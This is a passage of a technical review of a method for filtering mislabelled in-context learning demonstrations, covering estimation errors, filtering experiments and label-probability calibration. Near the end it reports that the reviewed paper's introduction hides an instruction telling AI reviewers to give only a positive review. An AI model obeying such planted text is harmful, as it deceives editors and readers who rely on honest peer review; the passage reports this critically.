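The weak results for membership attacks do not directly imply that detecting wrong annotations will work poorly. Even after subtracting the loss of similar texts to remove differences in difficulty, a membership attack relies on the small effect of one document among billions of words. The Sample Cleanliness Score instead depends on whether an answer fits its question, which a model can learn from many documents, including ones that never mention the question.

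## Errors in the estimate of extrinsic bias, and ways to reduce them

Φ, the average intrinsic-corrected loss of the substitute answers, can have both random and systematic error. The random error comes from using a sample of only 50 substitutes from the corpus, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A larger sample does not reduce the systematic error, which comes from the kind of answers in the corpus.

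### Random error

Suppose the corrected losses for one query have a standard deviation of s across all the answers in the corpus. A single draw then has a variance of s². The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n draws has a variance of ns². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

standard error of Φ = s / √n

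The table uses s = 0.2. The last column shows the resulting error in the Sample Cleanliness Score of an entry whose recorded answer has a corrected loss of 0.60.

| Substitutes | Standard error of Φ | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

With a Φ of 0.90, this entry should score 1.5. About 95% of samples of 50 would give a score between 1.41 and 1.59. For samples of ten, the range is 1.29 to 1.71. The value of s is illustrative, because Liang and colleagues do not report the spread. Anyone who runs the method can calculate s for each query from the 50 ratios they already have.

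Halving the error takes four times as many substitutes. For Natural Questions, going from 50 to 200 would lower the standard error by 0.014 but raise the number of losses to compute from 500,000 to 2 million, which is probably not worthwhile. Liang and colleagues varied the number of substitutes on Natural Questions and SciQ with 60% of the annotations wrong, and found that using fewer made a negligible difference to how well the model answered questions. This suggests that random error is not the method's main weakness, though the test is indirect, because an error in Φ changes the answers only if it moves an entry across the filter's cut-off and that entry would have gone into a prompt.

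They also compared the two corpora at the same noise ratio. They varied no other choice that affects Φ except the scoring model. The case for every other remedy rests on the formula and on experiments in related fields.

### Bias from inverting the ratio

The recorded answer's corrected loss involves no sampling, so the score is Φ divided by a fixed number. Random error therefore does not push the score up or down on average, provided that the draws are independent and the expected value of Φ equals the average for this query over the whole corpus.

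Liang and colleagues first write the correction in inverted form, as the corrected loss divided by Φ. This version is slightly too high on average. For example, if the true Φ is 0.90 and the sample gives 0.80 or 1.00 with equal probability, the average of 1/Φ is 1.125, while the true value is about 1.111.

| | Φ = 0.80 | Φ = 1.00 | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ / 0.60 | 1.333 | 1.667 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
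| 0.60 / Φ | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.667 |

Underestimating a divisor raises the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The resulting relative bias is approximately s²/(nΦ²). With s = 0.2 and Φ = 0.90, it is 0.5% for ten substitutes and 0.1% for 50, far below the random error. Both versions rank a given set of entries identically, so the bias matters only when averaging the inverted scores or comparing them with a fixed number.

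### Errors that many entries share

Using the same 50 substitutes for every query correlates the errors in Φ, which makes comparisons between entries more precise. Suppose four fifths of the variance in the ratios comes from differences between substitutes that are the same for every query. The difference between two queries' Φ then has a standard error of 0.040 with 50 fresh draws for each query, but only 0.018 with a shared set, because most of the error cancels.

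However, the remaining error can affect a whole group of questions. If 10% of the corpus consists of dates, a sample of 50 contains five on average, but about 6% of samples contain nine or more. Suppose dates have an average ratio of 0.80 after a date question, and other answers 0.91. A sample with nine dates instead of five then lowers Φ by about 0.01 for every date question in the pool. Averaging over a thousand date questions would not remove this small shift, because they all use the same nine dates.

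Drawing new substitutes for each query would make these errors independent, but it would also make comparisons noisier and require more calculations. To check the estimates without new calculations, one can split the 50 substitutes into two sets of 25 and score every entry with each set. This identifies the entries that the filter would keep with one set and remove with the other.

### Extreme ratios

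A single substitute can distort Φ if the model predicts it very well without a query. Suppose a famous quotation has a loss of 0.05 on its own and 0.50 after an unrelated question, a ratio of 10. If the other 49 substitutes average 0.90, this one raises Φ to 1.08, a larger error than a sample of 50 would normally produce.

The median would ignore the quotation, and so would a trimmed mean, which leaves out a few of the highest and lowest ratios. Another option is to average the losses before dividing:

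alternative Φ = average of L(y′|x) / average of L(y′)

If the other substitutes have losses of 4.0 without the question and 3.6 with it, this version gives 0.902 with the quotation included. This version has its own small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Robust averages can also discard useful information. Suppose 20 of the substitutes are dates with a ratio of 0.80 and the other 30 have a ratio of 0.97. The mean is 0.90 and the median is 0.97. The dates do not affect the median, although they are the best comparison for a date question. A lightly trimmed mean is probably safer.

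### Correct answers among the substitutes

The method treats the substitutes as wrong answers, but some may be right by chance. If 5% are correct, with a corrected loss of 0.50 instead of 0.90, then:

Φ = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88

The fall of 0.02 equals the standard error with 100 substitutes, so with more than 100 this error would be larger than the random error. For an entry whose recorded answer is correct and also has a loss of 0.50, the score falls from 1.80 to 1.76.

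The share of correct substitutes depends on the question. Few substitutes will be "1912", but if "1" is in the shared set, at least 2% of the substitutes are correct for every question whose answer is "1". In a pool of yes-or-no questions, half of the substitutes could be correct. Φ would then be 0.70 and the score 1.40, so correct answers to these questions would look more suspicious than correct answers to other questions.

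The same problem occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar items similar embeddings and dissimilar items different ones. Researchers usually draw the "dissimilar" items at random, and some turn out to belong to the same class. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, estimate the average over truly dissimilar items by subtracting the expected contribution of the accidental matches. Applied to Φ, with c as the share of correct substitutes, their idea gives:

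corrected Φ = (Φ − c × average loss of correct answers) / (1 − c)

With the numbers above, this is (0.88 − 0.025)/0.95, which recovers 0.90. In experiments by Chuang and colleagues, the correction improved accuracy on STL10, a set of photographs, by 4.26% and helped on four of six sentence-classification tasks. They also proved that the sampling error of their corrected loss has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, the same rate as the standard error of Φ.

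Transferring the correction is harder than the formula suggests, because it requires the loss of a correct answer and the pool may not contain one. The obvious stand-in is the recorded answer. But if S is the original score, the corrected score then becomes:

(S − c) / (1 − c)

If c is the same for every entry, the correction only shifts and stretches the scale. The ranking does not change, and a mixture model fitted to the scores would divide the pool in the same place. The correction can help only if c varies between questions. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) replaces the constant rate in the method of Chuang and colleagues with one that depends on the sample. For annotations, the rate could be higher for yes-or-no questions and small numbers than for names.

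Removing the correct substitutes is more direct. *RzenEmbed* (2025), a system for searching across text and other media, drops any sampled "wrong" item whose similarity to the correct one exceeds a threshold. A version for annotations could drop substitutes that match the recorded answer or one of its aliases, such as "April 1912" for "1912". When the recorded answer is wrong, this would leave any correct substitutes in place, which is harmless to the comparison because they lower Φ and therefore the wrong entry's score.

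Similarity between embeddings would be a risky test for dates and numbers. "1912" and "1913" probably have similar embeddings, so the test could discard "1913" as a substitute for "1912", even though it is wrong and makes an excellent substitute. A list of aliases, or a rule that converts dates to one format, would avoid this. A stronger model could instead check all 500,000 pairs of questions and substitutes in Natural Questions, but it would be simpler to use that model to check the 10,000 recorded answers directly.

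### Answers of the wrong type

Most random substitutes are the wrong type of answer. If the question is "When did the *Titanic* sink?", a model can tell that a person's name is implausible without knowing anything about the ship, because the question calls for a date. Φ therefore partly measures how badly the substitutes mismatch the expected type of answer, and a wrong date can get a high score just because it is a date.

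In the invented example below, the open question is one where the wording says little about the type of answer.

| Entry | Corrected loss | Φ, random substitutes | Score | Φ, substitutes of the right type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date for the *Titanic* | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| Correct answer to an open question | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 1.30 |

The correct answer ranks first when the substitutes are of the right type, but falls behind the wrong date when they are random. The mismatch should matter most for relevant noise, where the wrong annotation is usually of the right type. Irrelevant noise is often of the wrong type, so even a comparison based mainly on type will detect much of it.

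*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, gives evidence that the choice of wrong answers matters. Its error analysis compares the probability of the true answer with those of several wrong ones. On 346 questions, the wrong answers that people had marked in advance as the strongest were more probable than the true answer about two thirds of the time, while simple negations of the true answer were easy for the models to reject. A model could thus look reliable or unreliable on the same questions depending on which wrong answers are used.

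Matching the substitutes to the type of answer would make Φ a stricter standard. They should match the type the question calls for, even if the recorded answer is of another type. Suppose the *Titanic* question calls for a date, but the entry records "the Bee Gees", with a corrected loss of 1.00. This answer scores 0.80 against dates, whose losses average 0.80, but would score 1.00 against other band names, whose losses might also average 1.00. The correct answer, with a loss of 0.60, scores 1.33 against the same dates, so matching the question separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

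The comparison of corpora by Liang and colleagues does not test this remedy, because changing the corpus alters the mix of types but still gives every question in the dataset the same mix. A practical version could keep one shared set of dates, one of people and one of places, so that questions of the same type still share most of their random error. In a very noisy pool, one would have to find the dates by recognising them among the answers rather than by collecting the answers to "when" questions, since most of those could be noise.

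Closer matches also increase the risk of including correct answers. If the substitutes for a counting question are the numbers from 1 to 10, one in ten could be right. The same trade-off applies to search engines that compare embeddings, because developers train them on relevant and irrelevant passages for each query. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports results on MS MARCO, a set of web searches, using a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant passages move up the results. The score was 0.261 when training used other queries' passages as irrelevant examples, 0.299 when it used passages that shared words with the query, and 0.330 when the system kept searching for the irrelevant passages that were hardest to tell from relevant ones.

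But Wischounig and colleagues also cite an estimate that 70% of the top-ranked passages without a relevance label were relevant. A later system that filtered these out scored 0.370, although it may have differed in other ways. On Natural Questions, filtering raised a retrieval score from 81.9 to 84.1. These gains come from training search engines rather than estimating an average, so they do not predict how much Φ would improve. They do suggest both matching types and removing correct answers.

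### The length cap

Tightening the limit on edit distance would not make the substitutes more similar in meaning or type. When two answers have no tokens in common, their edit distance is the length of the longer one. A limit at least as large as the recorded answer's length therefore only restricts how long an unrelated substitute may be. A lower limit would exclude every unrelated substitute and admit only partial copies. For "Barney Stinson is the mother", that might leave "Barney Stinson is the father".

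The cap also sets no minimum length, so a one-token substitute is acceptable for a twenty-token annotation. Getting substitutes of similar length requires an explicit range, such as within two tokens of the recorded answer, and getting substitutes of similar meaning requires a different measure.

### Long answers

The method misses long wrong annotations more often than short ones. In Liang and colleagues' analysis of its mistakes on WebQuestions with 40% relevant noise, 36% of the wrong annotations it missed had more than seven tokens, compared with 12% of the wrong annotations it detected and 14% of the correct annotations it recognised.

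The overall miss rate is not reported, but an assumed rate can illustrate the effect of answer length. About 504 of the pool's 1,261 entries would be wrong. If the method missed a fifth of these, it would miss about 36 of the 84 with long answers (43%) and 65 of the 420 with short ones (15%). Most of the missed annotations were still short, so length explains only some of the failures.

Liang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the more complex probability distributions of longer annotations, and suggest normalising probabilities for length as a possible remedy. But L(y|x) is already an average over tokens, and the number of tokens cancels when L(y|x) is divided by L(y), so normalising again in the same way would change nothing.

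A more specific explanation is that long wrong answers often contain many words that the question makes easy to predict. In "Barney Stinson is the mother", only the name is wrong, and "is the mother" repeats the question. The next table compares two invented answers, one with two tokens and one with eight. In both, the token that makes the answer wrong has a loss of 6 with or without the question. Every other token has a loss of 2 without the question and 0.3 with it.

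| | Total loss without the question | Total loss with it | Ratio | Score if Φ is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 8 | 6.3 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eight tokens | 20 | 8.1 | 0.41 | 2.10 |

The two answers are equally wrong, but the longer one looks much cleaner because the seven easy tokens dominate its ratio.

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dilution in choosing worked solutions for training by average log-probability. This method favoured solutions with longer steps, because the first token of a step is usually hard to predict and the later tokens dilute its effect on the average. In one example, an eight-token step beginning "But again" had an average log-probability of −2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening had −0.41.

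They tested two remedies: leaving out the first token of each step, and using regression to estimate and subtract the effect of the share of tokens that come first in a step. Compared with models trained with the best earlier method of this kind, models trained on the resulting selections were on average about 6.28% more accurate with the first remedy and 9.08% with the second. Leaving out the first token would work poorly for short annotations, since it would delete a one-word answer entirely. Regression on length is feasible, but if wrong answers in a pool really are longer than correct ones, it would also remove a useful clue to which answers are wrong.

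Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found the same problem in systems that recommend products by generating their titles. Summing log-probabilities favoured short titles, and dividing by the number of tokens favoured long ones, because they contain more nearly certain tokens. They replaced the token count with a measure based on how many continuations the catalogue allows at each step. A choice among 1,024 tokens counts as 10, a choice between two as 1, and a forced token as 0. Together with a second correction for the length of the titles in the prompt, this improved a measure of ranking quality by 16.82% on average.

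No catalogue limits the next token in a free-text answer, but the same principle suggests giving less weight to words that already appear in the question. One way would be to shorten "Barney Stinson is the mother" to "Barney Stinson" before scoring it. Substitutes of similar length would help less, because a random sentence from another entry rarely repeats the words of the question. Classification has a related problem when labels differ in length, but the list of labels is fixed, so a separate calibration is possible.

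## Filtering the pool, and what the experiments show

The Sample Cleanliness Score ranks the entries in a pool but doesn't set a cutoff between right and wrong annotations. To set one, Liang and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture model to all the scores, which gives each entry a probability of being noise. They delete every entry with a probability above 0.5.

### From scores to deletions

The mixture model treats the scores as a blend of two bell curves, one for correct annotations and one for wrong ones. Each curve has a mean, a standard deviation and a weight, which is its share of the pool. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation estimates these values from the scores alone, without labels marking which annotations are wrong. It starts from a rough guess, calculates the probability that each score belongs to each curve, re-estimates the curves from those probabilities, and repeats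 until the values settle. The method treats the curve with the lower mean as the one for wrong annotations.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of noise for an entry with score S:

P(noise | S) = w₁f₁(S) / [w₁f₁(S) + w₂f₂(S)]

Here f₁ and f₂ are the heights of the noise curve and the clean curve at S, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Suppose wrong annotations have a mean score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and correct ones have a mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

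| Score | P(noise) if 20% of the pool is wrong | P(noise) if 80% is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 1.20 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 1.30 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

An entry with a score of 1.20 stays in the first pool but not in the second. The cut-off adapts to the amount of noise, and nobody has to supply the noise ratio.

The mixture model fits two curves even when every annotation is correct, so it may label the hardest correct entries as noise. It can also misjudge extreme scores. In the example, a score of 0.4 is far worse than the average wrong annotation's, but its probability of being noise is only 0.31 even in the noisier pool, because the clean curve is wider and therefore higher than the noise curve at that score. Such low scores are probably rare.

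After the deletions, random selection, TopK or DPP chooses demonstrations from the remaining pool. Liang and colleagues mention replacing each suspect demonstration with its nearest clean neighbour, as local perplexity ranking does, but prefer deletion because it is simpler and shrinks the pool. With TopK, deletion and replacement should often give similar prompts, since TopK moves on to the next-closest entry when one is missing.

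The exact threshold seems to matter little. On Natural Questions and SciQ with 60% noise, results barely changed for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9.

### Scores before and after filtering

Liang and colleagues tested the filter on Natural Questions, WebQuestions, SciQ and SQuAD, with test sets of 500 to 1,213 questions. They used Llama-2-7B both to score the pools and to answer the questions. They tested all three selection rules, both types of noise and noise ratios of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They do not name their metric, which is presumably exact match, as in Gao and colleagues' tests on the same datasets. The table shows TopK's scores with and without the filter.

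| Dataset | Clean pool | 80% irrelevant noise | 80% relevant noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 17.40 → 16.33 | 5.33 → 15.40 | 7.33 → 13.80 |
| WebQuestions | 44.11 → 36.33 | 7.09 → 29.29 | 14.48 → 26.30 |
| SciQ | 74.14 → 74.66 | 18.56 → 75.34 | 48.22 → 74.71 |
| SQuAD | 34.47 → 35.33 | 17.63 → 36.37 | 26.03 → 35.83 |

Across all the noisy pools and selection rules, the filter raised the score in 95 of 96 comparisons, and the one loss was 0.2 points. The gains did not come from shrinking the pool. As a control, Liang and colleagues deleted the same share of entries at random, which leaves the noise ratio roughly unchanged. On SciQ with 80% irrelevant noise, TopK scored 20.75 after random deletion and 75.34 after filtering.

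According to the paper's abstract, performance with the filter is comparable to performance with a fully clean pool. This is true for SciQ and SQuAD at every noise ratio. On Natural Questions, TopK scored only 17.40 with a clean pool, and with the filter it fell 2.0 points below that with 80% irrelevant noise and 3.6 points below with relevant noise. The claim does not hold on WebQuestions, where TopK lost 7.8 points when the filter ran on a clean pool and recovered to only about two thirds of its clean score at 80% irrelevant noise.

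The two datasets with full recovery are also the two where similarity doesn't help. With clean pools, TopK scored slightly lower than random selection on SciQ (74.14 against 74.83) and on SQuAD (34.47 against 34.70). Any correct demonstration seems to work on these datasets, so deleting close matches does no harm. On WebQuestions, TopK scored 44.11 and random selection 22.64, so close matches help a great deal.

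### Why WebQuestions does not recover

The WebQuestions pool has only 1,261 entries. At 80% noise, even a perfect filter would leave about 252, and many test questions would lose their closest match, so some of the shortfall is unavoidable. But a perfect filter would delete nothing from a clean pool, so the 7.8-point loss on the clean pool must come mainly from deleting correct entries.

Random selection helps to separate the two effects, because its score depends on the proportion of remaining annotations that are correct and hardly at all on how many entries remain. After filtering at 80% irrelevant noise, it scored 23.22 on WebQuestions, slightly above its clean score. Nearly all the remaining annotations were therefore probably correct, and filtering had left TopK with examples less similar to the test inputs.

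Relevant noise was harder to remove. At 80% noise, random selection with the filter scored 19.62 on WebQuestions and 12.33 on Natural Questions, close to its scores without the filter at 20% noise (19.37 and 12.13). This suggests that the filter cut the share of plausible wrong answers from 80% to about 20%. The estimate is rough because filtering also changes the mix of questions in the pool, but 20% is far below the 53% that local perplexity ranking would leave even in the best case.

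Liang and colleagues warn that the filter may discard valid but unusual entries, particularly in specialised subjects that were rare in the model's training data. They do not report how many correct entries the filter deleted or how many wrong ones it missed, only that the missed ones tended to be longer.

*TraceICL* (2026), a method for prompts that combine images and text, keeps doubtful demonstrations but reduces their influence on the answer, on the grounds that discarding them introduces selection bias. A small model calculates the average log-probability of each recorded answer given its question and image. The method standardises these values across the selected demonstrations and turns them into weights that sum to 1. If two demonstrations have standardised values of 1 and −1, and the method's temperature setting is 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

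This could suit WebQuestions, where a close match with a doubtful answer might still be useful. But the average log-probability is the negative of L(y|x), so the weights contain both intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Weighting the demonstrations by their Sample Cleanliness Scores would be an obvious combination to test.

### Different scoring models

Liang and colleagues also measured detection directly, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct annotation gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing. They compared the Sample Cleanliness Score with the raw loss L(y|x) on Natural Questions with 40% relevant noise. The last column below gives TopK's score in the same setting when each model did the filtering and Llama-2-7B answered the questions. Without a filter, TopK scored 13.53.

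| Scoring model | Gain in AUC | TopK score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.216 | 14.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.148 | 15.87 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.140 | 16.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.118 | 16.47 |

The corrections improved detection with all four models by a useful margin. A gain of 0.148 means that about 15 more pairs in every 100 are ordered correctly. These results are the most direct evidence that the score works better than raw loss, although they cover only one dataset at one noise ratio.

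The paper reports only the gains in AUC, not the AUCs themselves, so GPT-Neo-1.3B could have gone from 0.55 to 0.77 or from 0.75 to 0.97, which would make it a much better filter. The last column suggests the lower range, since the model with the largest gain in detection had the smallest gain in answers. With DPP in the same setting, filtering with GPT-Neo-1.3B gave 14.07, the same score as without a filter. Raw loss from a weak model was probably a poor detector, which left more room for improvement.

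Liang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit substantially more from the corrections, and that using GPT-Neo-1.3B lowers final performance only negligibly. Only one model supports the claim about smaller models, because Gemma-2b gained slightly less than Llama-2-7B. The claim about GPT-Neo-1.3B is true of SciQ but not of Natural Questions with relevant noise. At 60% noise, GPT-Neo-1.3B raised TopK's score by 1.5 points, compared with 3.3 for Llama-2-7B. Gemma-2b did about as well as the larger models in most settings, so it looks like the better choice for saving computation.

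### Comparisons the experiments lack

No experiment separates the effects of the two corrections. That would require filtering the same pools by the raw loss, the intrinsic-corrected loss and the full score. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that the gains come almost entirely from dividing by L(y). This matters in practice because estimating extrinsic bias takes about 96% of the loss calculations for Natural Questions. Using fewer substitutes works nearly as well, but that could be because a small sample is enough to estimate Φ or because Φ has little effect on which entries the filter keeps.

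The experiments also don't include a score without demonstrations. When 80% of the examples in a pool are wrong, using none of them is a serious alternative that takes no extra work.

A plain text search would be another useful baseline for SQuAD, where the answers are phrases from the accompanying passage. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the name of a streaming service. The passage contains the correct answer, "Tidal", but not the irrelevant wrong answer, "village", or the relevant wrong answer, "Spotify". Deleting every entry whose answer is missing from its passage would catch both errors without a language model. The search would be less reliable on SciQ, because a passage can have "one" where the annotation has "1". In both datasets, the passage gives the scoring model strong evidence about the right answer. Natural Questions and WebQuestions provide no passage,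 so the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and these are the datasets where recovery was incomplete.

Two choices in the set-up could make the main results look better than a user should expect. First, Liang and colleagues report whichever corpus of substitutes gave the higher score, a choice that a user without correct answers to score against could not make. The effect seems small. The comparison of scoring models, which used only the external corpus, shares 24 settings with the main results, on Natural Questions and SciQ. In those settings, the main figure was at most 0.46 points higher. In seven of them it was lower, by up to 0.81 points, which should be impossible if both tables describe the same runs.

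The other choice is a setting of the mixture model that varies by dataset: 4 for WebQuestions, 5 for Natural Questions, 10 for SciQ and 12.5 for SQuAD. The paper does not explain the setting, but its name, "gmm_part_thres", suggests a limit on which scores enter the fit. Such a limit would make sense because an answer that the model can copy from a passage may have a loss close to zero and therefore a very high score. For example, a Φ of 0.80 and a corrected loss of 0.05 give a score of 16. The paper also does not say how the researchers chose the four values. If they picked them by comparing final scores, the results are too optimistic, and someone with a new pool would have no such scores to compare.

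Small differences in the results deserve little weight. With 500 test questions and a score of 16, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the paper doesn't report the spread across its three seeds. The gains of 20 to 57 points are far too large to be due to chance.

The text also differs from the tables in one place. According to the text, the filter improved TopK on SciQ by 37.94 points at 80% irrelevant noise. In the table, the gain is 37.94 points at 60% noise (from 36.95 to 74.89) and 56.78 points at 80%. The published introduction also contains an instruction for AI reviewers to give only a positive review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found the same instruction in the paper's first preprint. Its presence is a reason to rely on the tables rather than the text.

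### The comparison with local perplexity ranking

Liang and colleagues' filter beat local perplexity ranking in every noisy setting they tested, usually by a wide margin. But local ranking did far worse in their experiments than in Gao and colleagues'. The table shows how many points local ranking added to TopK's score in each paper.

| Dataset | Clean: Gao | Clean: Liang | 60% irrelevant: Gao | 60% irrelevant: Liang | 60% relevant: Gao | 60% relevant: Liang |
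|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −1.1 | −4.7 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +3.5 | −2.9 |
| WebQuestions | −0.9 | −17.6 | +6.5 | −1.4 | +2.4 | −7.1 |
| SciQ | +1.4 | −4.9 | +18.8 | +4.3 | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| SQuAD | +0.3 | +0.4 | +12.2 | −2.7 | +7.0 | −5.4 |

The two papers' set-ups differ. Gao and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2-7B and drew pools of up to 20,000 entries, while three of Liang and colleagues' four pools had 10,000 or fewer. In a small pool, an entry's nearest neighbours are further away, so their perplexities are less comparable and a replacement is less relevant. Pool size could therefore explain much of the damage on WebQuestions. It can't explain the SQuAD result, because Liang and colleagues also had 20,000 entries there. Other differences must matter on SQuAD, since even without filtering the clean score was 57 in one paper and 34 in the other.

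There may also be a reporting error. On Natural Questions, the four scores for local ranking under relevant noise are identical to two decimal places for TopK and DPP. Two selection rules are very unlikely to agree that closely on all four scores, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

The advantage over local ranking is therefore less certain than the advantage over no filtering. It probably holds at high noise ratios, where Gao and colleagues' results were also weak. At noise ratios of 20 or 40%, a fair comparison would need to run both methods on the same pools, with settings that reproduce the original results.

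### Newer models

The language models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier and have at most about 7 billion parameters. No replication of the filter on newer models seems to have been published. A stronger model might detect wrong annotations better because it can answer more questions correctly. It might also benefit less from the filter, if bad demonstrations affect its answers less.

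Recent results on classification give little support to the second idea. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* reports that similar examples with plausible wrong labels still misled current models that choose from a fixed list of options. When 30% of the pool had such labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 points on Jev, a commercial model of this kind, and by an average of 12.6 points on six others. Four of those six did worse than with no examples.

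The same experiments support deleting mislabeled examples, if one knows which labels are wrong. For queries with three correct examples in the prompt, removing examples lowered the score by 13.1 points less on average than giving them wrong labels. Finding the wrong labels was difficult. A simple filter that dropped entries whose labels differed from those Jev gave without examples did not help. Correcting a random 10% of the pool recovered only 0.7 points, and correcting the 10% that appeared most often in prompts recovered 1.0.

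The simple filter may have failed because it removed correctly labelled examples that the model would have got wrong, as well as mislabelled ones. Those correctly labelled examples may be the most useful ones to show the model. Liang and colleagues' filter runs the same risk when one model both scores the pool and answers the questions. But Jev's result does not contradict theirs, because dropping every label that doesn't match the model's answer is a much cruder test than the Sample Cleanliness Score, and Jev's task was classification rather than free text.

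Correctly labelled demonstrations can also lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested this on models from Llama-2 to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4. For film reviews, they changed sentences such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say…" and updated the label from positive to negative. With 32 demonstrations in the prompt, replacing some of the originals with these altered versions consistently lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, in some cases to below the level without demonstrations. Adding irrelevant numbers to maths problems, without changing the answers, could also lower accuracy. Accuracy fell more for smaller models and harder tasks. Because the altered demonstrations are all correctly labelled, even a perfect filter for wrong answers would leave them in the pool.

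## Correcting label probabilities in classification

In classification, the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a user can correct its tilt towards one of them in the output and leave the pool alone. This is useful even when every annotation is right, because the order of the demonstrations and the label words themselves also skew the answers. Most methods subtract an estimated offset from each label's log-probability:

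corrected score = log P(label | prompt, query) − offset for that label

The label with the highest corrected score becomes the answer. Ideally, the offset is the part of a label's score that doesn't depend on the query. Subtracting a logarithm from a log probability is the same as dividing the probability, so some papers write the correction as a division.

Zhao and colleagues call the procedure calibration because they liken it to zeroing a weighing scale. This is different from statistical calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

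The methods differ mainly in where the offset comes from.

| Method | Source of the offset | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | An input without content, such as "N/A" | The model tilts as much on this input as on real queries |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task's own texts | Shuffled words keep the tilt but give no evidence for any label |
| Batch calibration | The average over many real queries | The labels are about equally common in the batch |
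| Option permutation | The same options under different letters | The preference for a letter is the same for every question |
| Normalised contextual calibration | An input without content, with probabilities averaged over each label's tokens | Averaging makes short and long labels comparable |
| Surprise Calibration | How unexpected each demonstration's label was | A pattern learned from labelled data holds for new prompts |

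### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues replace the query with a content-free input. In one prompt with two demonstrations, "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for the input "N/A". An unbiased model would give 50%. To correct the bias, they divide each label's probability for a real query by its probability for the content-free input. The following calculation uses invented numbers with a stronger bias.

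| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Query | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Query ÷ content-free input | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The answer changes from positive to negative because the model gives "positive" a lower probability for the query than for "N/A". With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.8.

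Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and the marker that stands for a masked word. The same offsets apply to every query that uses the same demonstrations. The method raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy less dependent on the choice of prompt.

The correction can also subtract the content-free probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two labels, both versions give the same answers, but with three they can differ. If the content-free probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and the query's are 0.72, 0.10 and 0.18, division favours the third label (a ratio of 1.8 against 1.2 for the first) and subtraction favours the first (a difference of 0.12 against 0.08). In tests, division worked better for classification and subtraction worked better for free text, where the method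 corrects the first token's probabilities across a vocabulary of about 50,000. Division probably does worse there because most of those tokens have tiny probabilities, and dividing by a tiny number can give an irrelevant token the highest score.

### Random words and real queries

Content-free text can give a misleading estimate of bias when the input has two parts, as in QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that putting "N/A" in both places tilted Google's PaLM 2 towards "entailment", probably because the model treats the matching texts as evidence for that label. Subtracting the resulting offset then penalises "entailment" on every query.

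Later results support this for some tasks that compare texts, but not all. Tan and colleagues tried content-free inputs on five such tasks, using two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy fell on two entailment tasks, QNLI and RTE, and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But it rose by 3.4 and 12.8 points on MNLI, a third entailment task, and by 3.7 and 5.2 points on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases.

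Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, replace "N/A" with random words pooled from the task's unlabelled texts. Each sample has as many words as an average text, and they average the label probabilities over many samples. They reason that a task's vocabulary can bias the model's predictions. If the inputs are angry tweets, their typical words might make "hateful" more probable even for harmless messages, and "N/A" would not reveal this. Zhou and colleagues found that random words also gave a poor offset on QNLI. They suspect that the model picks up accidental relations among the random words.

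Batch calibration uses no artificial text. Zhou and colleagues run the model on a batch of M real, unlabelled queries and average each label's probability:

average for a label = (1/M) × [P(label | x₁) + … + P(label | x_M)]

Batch calibration divides each query's label probabilities by their averages over the batch. The model has to process the queries anyway, so the correction adds almost no computation. When queries arrive in small batches, a running average can replace the full one. If a label's probability averaged 0.70 over nine batches and averages 0.60 in the tenth, the estimate becomes 0.69. With one demonstration in the prompt, batch calibration had the best average accuracy of the methods compared on 13 classification tasks, on both a small and a large version of PaLM 2.

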